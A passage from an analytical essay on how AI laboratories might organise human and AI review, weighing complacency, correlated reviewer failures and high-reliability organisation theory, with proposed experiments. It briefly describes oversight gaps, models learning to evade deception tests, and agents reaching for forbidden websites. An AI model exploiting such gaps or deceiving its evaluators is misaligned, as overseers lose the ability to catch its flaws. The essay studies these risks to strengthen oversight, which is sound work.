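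On these figures, the complacent person is still worth having. She and the AI do slightly better than two attentive people, and would until she missed 80 percent of the flaws that the copies had missed. But the percentages leave out the amount of work. If two attentive people used to review work containing 100 flaws a month, they let four through. If agents now produce enough work to contain 1,000 flaws, the AI and an attentive person let through ten, and the AI and a complacent person let through 30, so more flaws escape even though review catches a larger share of them. With an attentive person, the number of flaws could quadruple before the laboratory was worse off, but with a complacent one it could grow by only a third. Sagan's argument about overcompensation therefore applies even if managers aren't reckless, because an ordinary increase in output can let more flaws through.

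Adding a second person could help a great deal or not at all. If both people stay attentive and independent, they and the AI together miss 0.2 percent of flaws. If sharing the job makes each person miss 45 percent instead of 20, the three together miss about 1 percent, the same as one attentive person and the AI would miss.

The person may also miss flaws even when paying attention. Bowkis and colleagues point out that when developers train an AI on human approval, the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones people don't notice. They also expect some mistakes to look so unlike human ones that reviewers won't know to look for them. In one of their examples, an agent testing whether a model is scheming gives the test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of ordinary flaws might catch far fewer of these.

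A laboratory could tell the two explanations apart by giving the same flawed work to a second reviewer who has not seen the AI's verdict. If she misses as many flaws, they are hard to see, and urging the staff to concentrate won't help much. If she misses far fewer, the laboratory should have its people read the work before they see the AI's verdict.

### Is a laboratory anything like an aircraft carrier?

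Dietterich argued in 2018 that in high-risk uses, people and AI together must form a high-reliability organization. He wanted the AI to watch its human colleagues for overconfidence and complacency, and to have the power to halt operations. He also thought nobody should use AI where the organization around it could not be reliable. Police in South Wales had tried face recognition at 15 public events, which produced 234 correct matches and 2,451 false alarms. Officers could still use it when they had time to check each match, but not when confronting someone who might be armed. A laboratory has a similar problem if its agents set off more alarms than the staff can investigate.

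Joshua Achiam of OpenAI took a related position in 2021, calling the rejection of other fields' safety practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" of people worried about AI. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* is partly a reply to him. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that could do nearly any intellectual work a person can.) Its author had colleagues who built a sensor for a spacecraft that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere, and they knew exactly what it had to measure, how often, and with how much error. Nobody could have written such a specification for Jeff Bezos in 1994, because much of what made Amazon successful had not been invented yet. An AI that can run a new kind of company is likewise valuable because it can work out things that nobody could specify in advance.

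The author nevertheless thinks that AGI will eventually need this kind of engineering, because it will have to behave well the first time it has a chance to seize power, just as the sensor had to work the first time it got near the sun. The author doesn't know how to meet both requirements. One reader objected that engineers could at least make AI extremely reliable at narrow tasks. The author replied that a car might be 99.99 percent reliable on a dry indoor track and still fail in cold rain.

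This exchange is mostly about engineering the AI, so it has less bearing on how to organize the people around it. A laboratory that can't specify how a general intelligence should behave can still specify who may start a training run and who may stop one. But the organizational lessons are also in doubt. According to the Alignment Forum's entry on *High reliability organizations*, differences in feedback and in the kinds of jobs limit what AI companies can learn from such organizations.

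NASA is probably a better comparison than the Navy. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators criticized NASA for not meeting the standards for high-reliability organizations. Boin and Schulman (2008), in *Assessing NASA's Safety Culture*, replied that the investigators had misread the research. They argued that NASA's human spaceflight programs had never been a high-reliability organization and could not be one. They therefore proposed judging NASA as a "reliability-seeking" organization, the term Rochlin had preferred.

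The shuttle flew 135 times in thirty years, fewer times than jets land on a carrier in one busy day. A laboratory trains few frontier models, and each differs from the last, so its staff can't learn to recognize a normal training run the way sailors recognize a normal landing. Schulman (2022) suggested, using the COVID-19 pandemic as an example, that some fields may be too uncertain for reliability to be a useful standard.

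Unlike an aircraft carrier, which can't learn flight operations by trial and error, a laboratory exists to experiment. Most of its failed experiments hurt nobody, and it would get very little done if it treated every failure as a near-disaster.

Feedback is often slower as well. A sailor knows within seconds whether the wire has stopped the jet, but a researcher who wrongly concludes that a model is honest may not find out for months. Bowkis and colleagues think this is especially dangerous in alignment research, because the laboratory may release a misaligned model before anyone discovers the error. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), by a former ExxonMobil engineer, adds that training a model to pass tests for deception may teach it to deceive better, which would hide a failure that people could otherwise see.

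Some alignment research does get quick feedback. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents worked on ten problems such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and their fixes were checked with tests chosen in advance. On average, the agents beat the best human ideas after six hours, and their best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. People did not have to judge each fix, but they had to choose tests that measured the right thing.

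The comparison with an aircraft carrier fits some parts of a laboratory much better than others. Handling alerts, controlling access to models and approving code changes are frequent, fairly repetitive jobs that staff can practice. Deciding whether the evidence shows that a new model is safe is a less frequent, less repetitive job that they can't practice. *Machine Failing* (2024), which traces military accidents to the way armed forces buy and develop software, suggests another limit to the comparison. Sailors operate equipment that others designed, but a laboratory's main product is software still under development, so watching its operations closely can't make up for bad design decisions.

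An automated organization can still be reliable. In *High Reliability in Digital Organizing*, Salovaara, Lyytinen and Penttinen (2019) studied a computer security company that had automated its core operations. They found that it depended on layers of people around the software who could notice situations its designers had not foreseen. But such a company constantly encounters new malicious programs, so it can learn from its mistakes faster than a laboratory that must judge a new model before releasing it.

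### How a laboratory could compare the theories

A laboratory could test these predictions by giving extra AI reviewers to half its teams, chosen at random, for a few months. A better model would affect all the teams, so comparing the two halves would separate its effect from that of the reviewers.

The laboratory would have to choose planted flaws that suit the question it is testing. A test with 100 ordinary flaws could hardly distinguish an attentive person from a complacent one, because about one flaw would get past the AI copies and the attentive person, and about three would get past the copies and the complacent one. It would be better to collect 50 flaws that all the AI copies had missed and hide them in ordinary work, where the attentive person would miss about 10 and the complacent one about 30. To test Perrow's theory, the laboratory would also need to plant pairs of changes that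 are harmless separately but dangerous together.

Detection times are easy to misread when agents work quickly. If a laboratory cuts the time it takes to find a flaw from four days to two but runs ten times as many experiments a day, five times as many experiments will depend on the flaw by the time anyone finds it. The laboratory should therefore measure detection time in both days and experiments.

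A rise in near-miss reports may reflect more danger or more honest reporting. American aviation's anonymous reporting system receives over 50,000 reports a year, according to the National Safety Council's *Book Review*, and the former head of the National Transportation Safety Board credits it with making flying much safer. People also have to decide what counts as a near miss. In *Categorizing errors in high‐reliability organizations*, Kutsch, Siala and colleagues (2025) found that staff at a large defense organization weighed several competing considerations in making that decision. A laboratory could define some near misses in advance, such as any attempt by an agent to reach a forbidden website, and compare the number of these attempts with what people reported.

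The table shows what each theory implies would happen if a laboratory added AI reviewers. Nearly all of these predictions are inferences. The exceptions are the point about shared failures, which both Bowkis and colleagues and Dung and Mai state, and the point about people checking less, which Lermen states.

| | Landau | HRO research | Perrow | Sagan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Planted flaws missed** | Fewer if the new reviewers fail separately, about the same if they are copies | Fewer if people keep the time, practice and authority to act on what reviewers find | Fewer single flaws, but little change for flaws that interact | Fewer at first, then possibly more as people check less |
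| **Time to detect a flaw** | Shorter if reviewers can disagree | Shorter if staff rehearse and have time to investigate | Perhaps fewer days, but more experiments affected | Longer for flaws that every AI reviewer approved |
| **Near-miss reports** | More, because reviewers disagree more often | More at first, then fewer serious ones as staff fix the causes | A continuing supply of unfamiliar kinds | Fewer from people, even if automatic logs show no improvement |
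| **Pace of work** | No clear prediction | Slower whenever something looks wrong | Faster, unless the laboratory adds delays | Faster or riskier, because managers feel protected |
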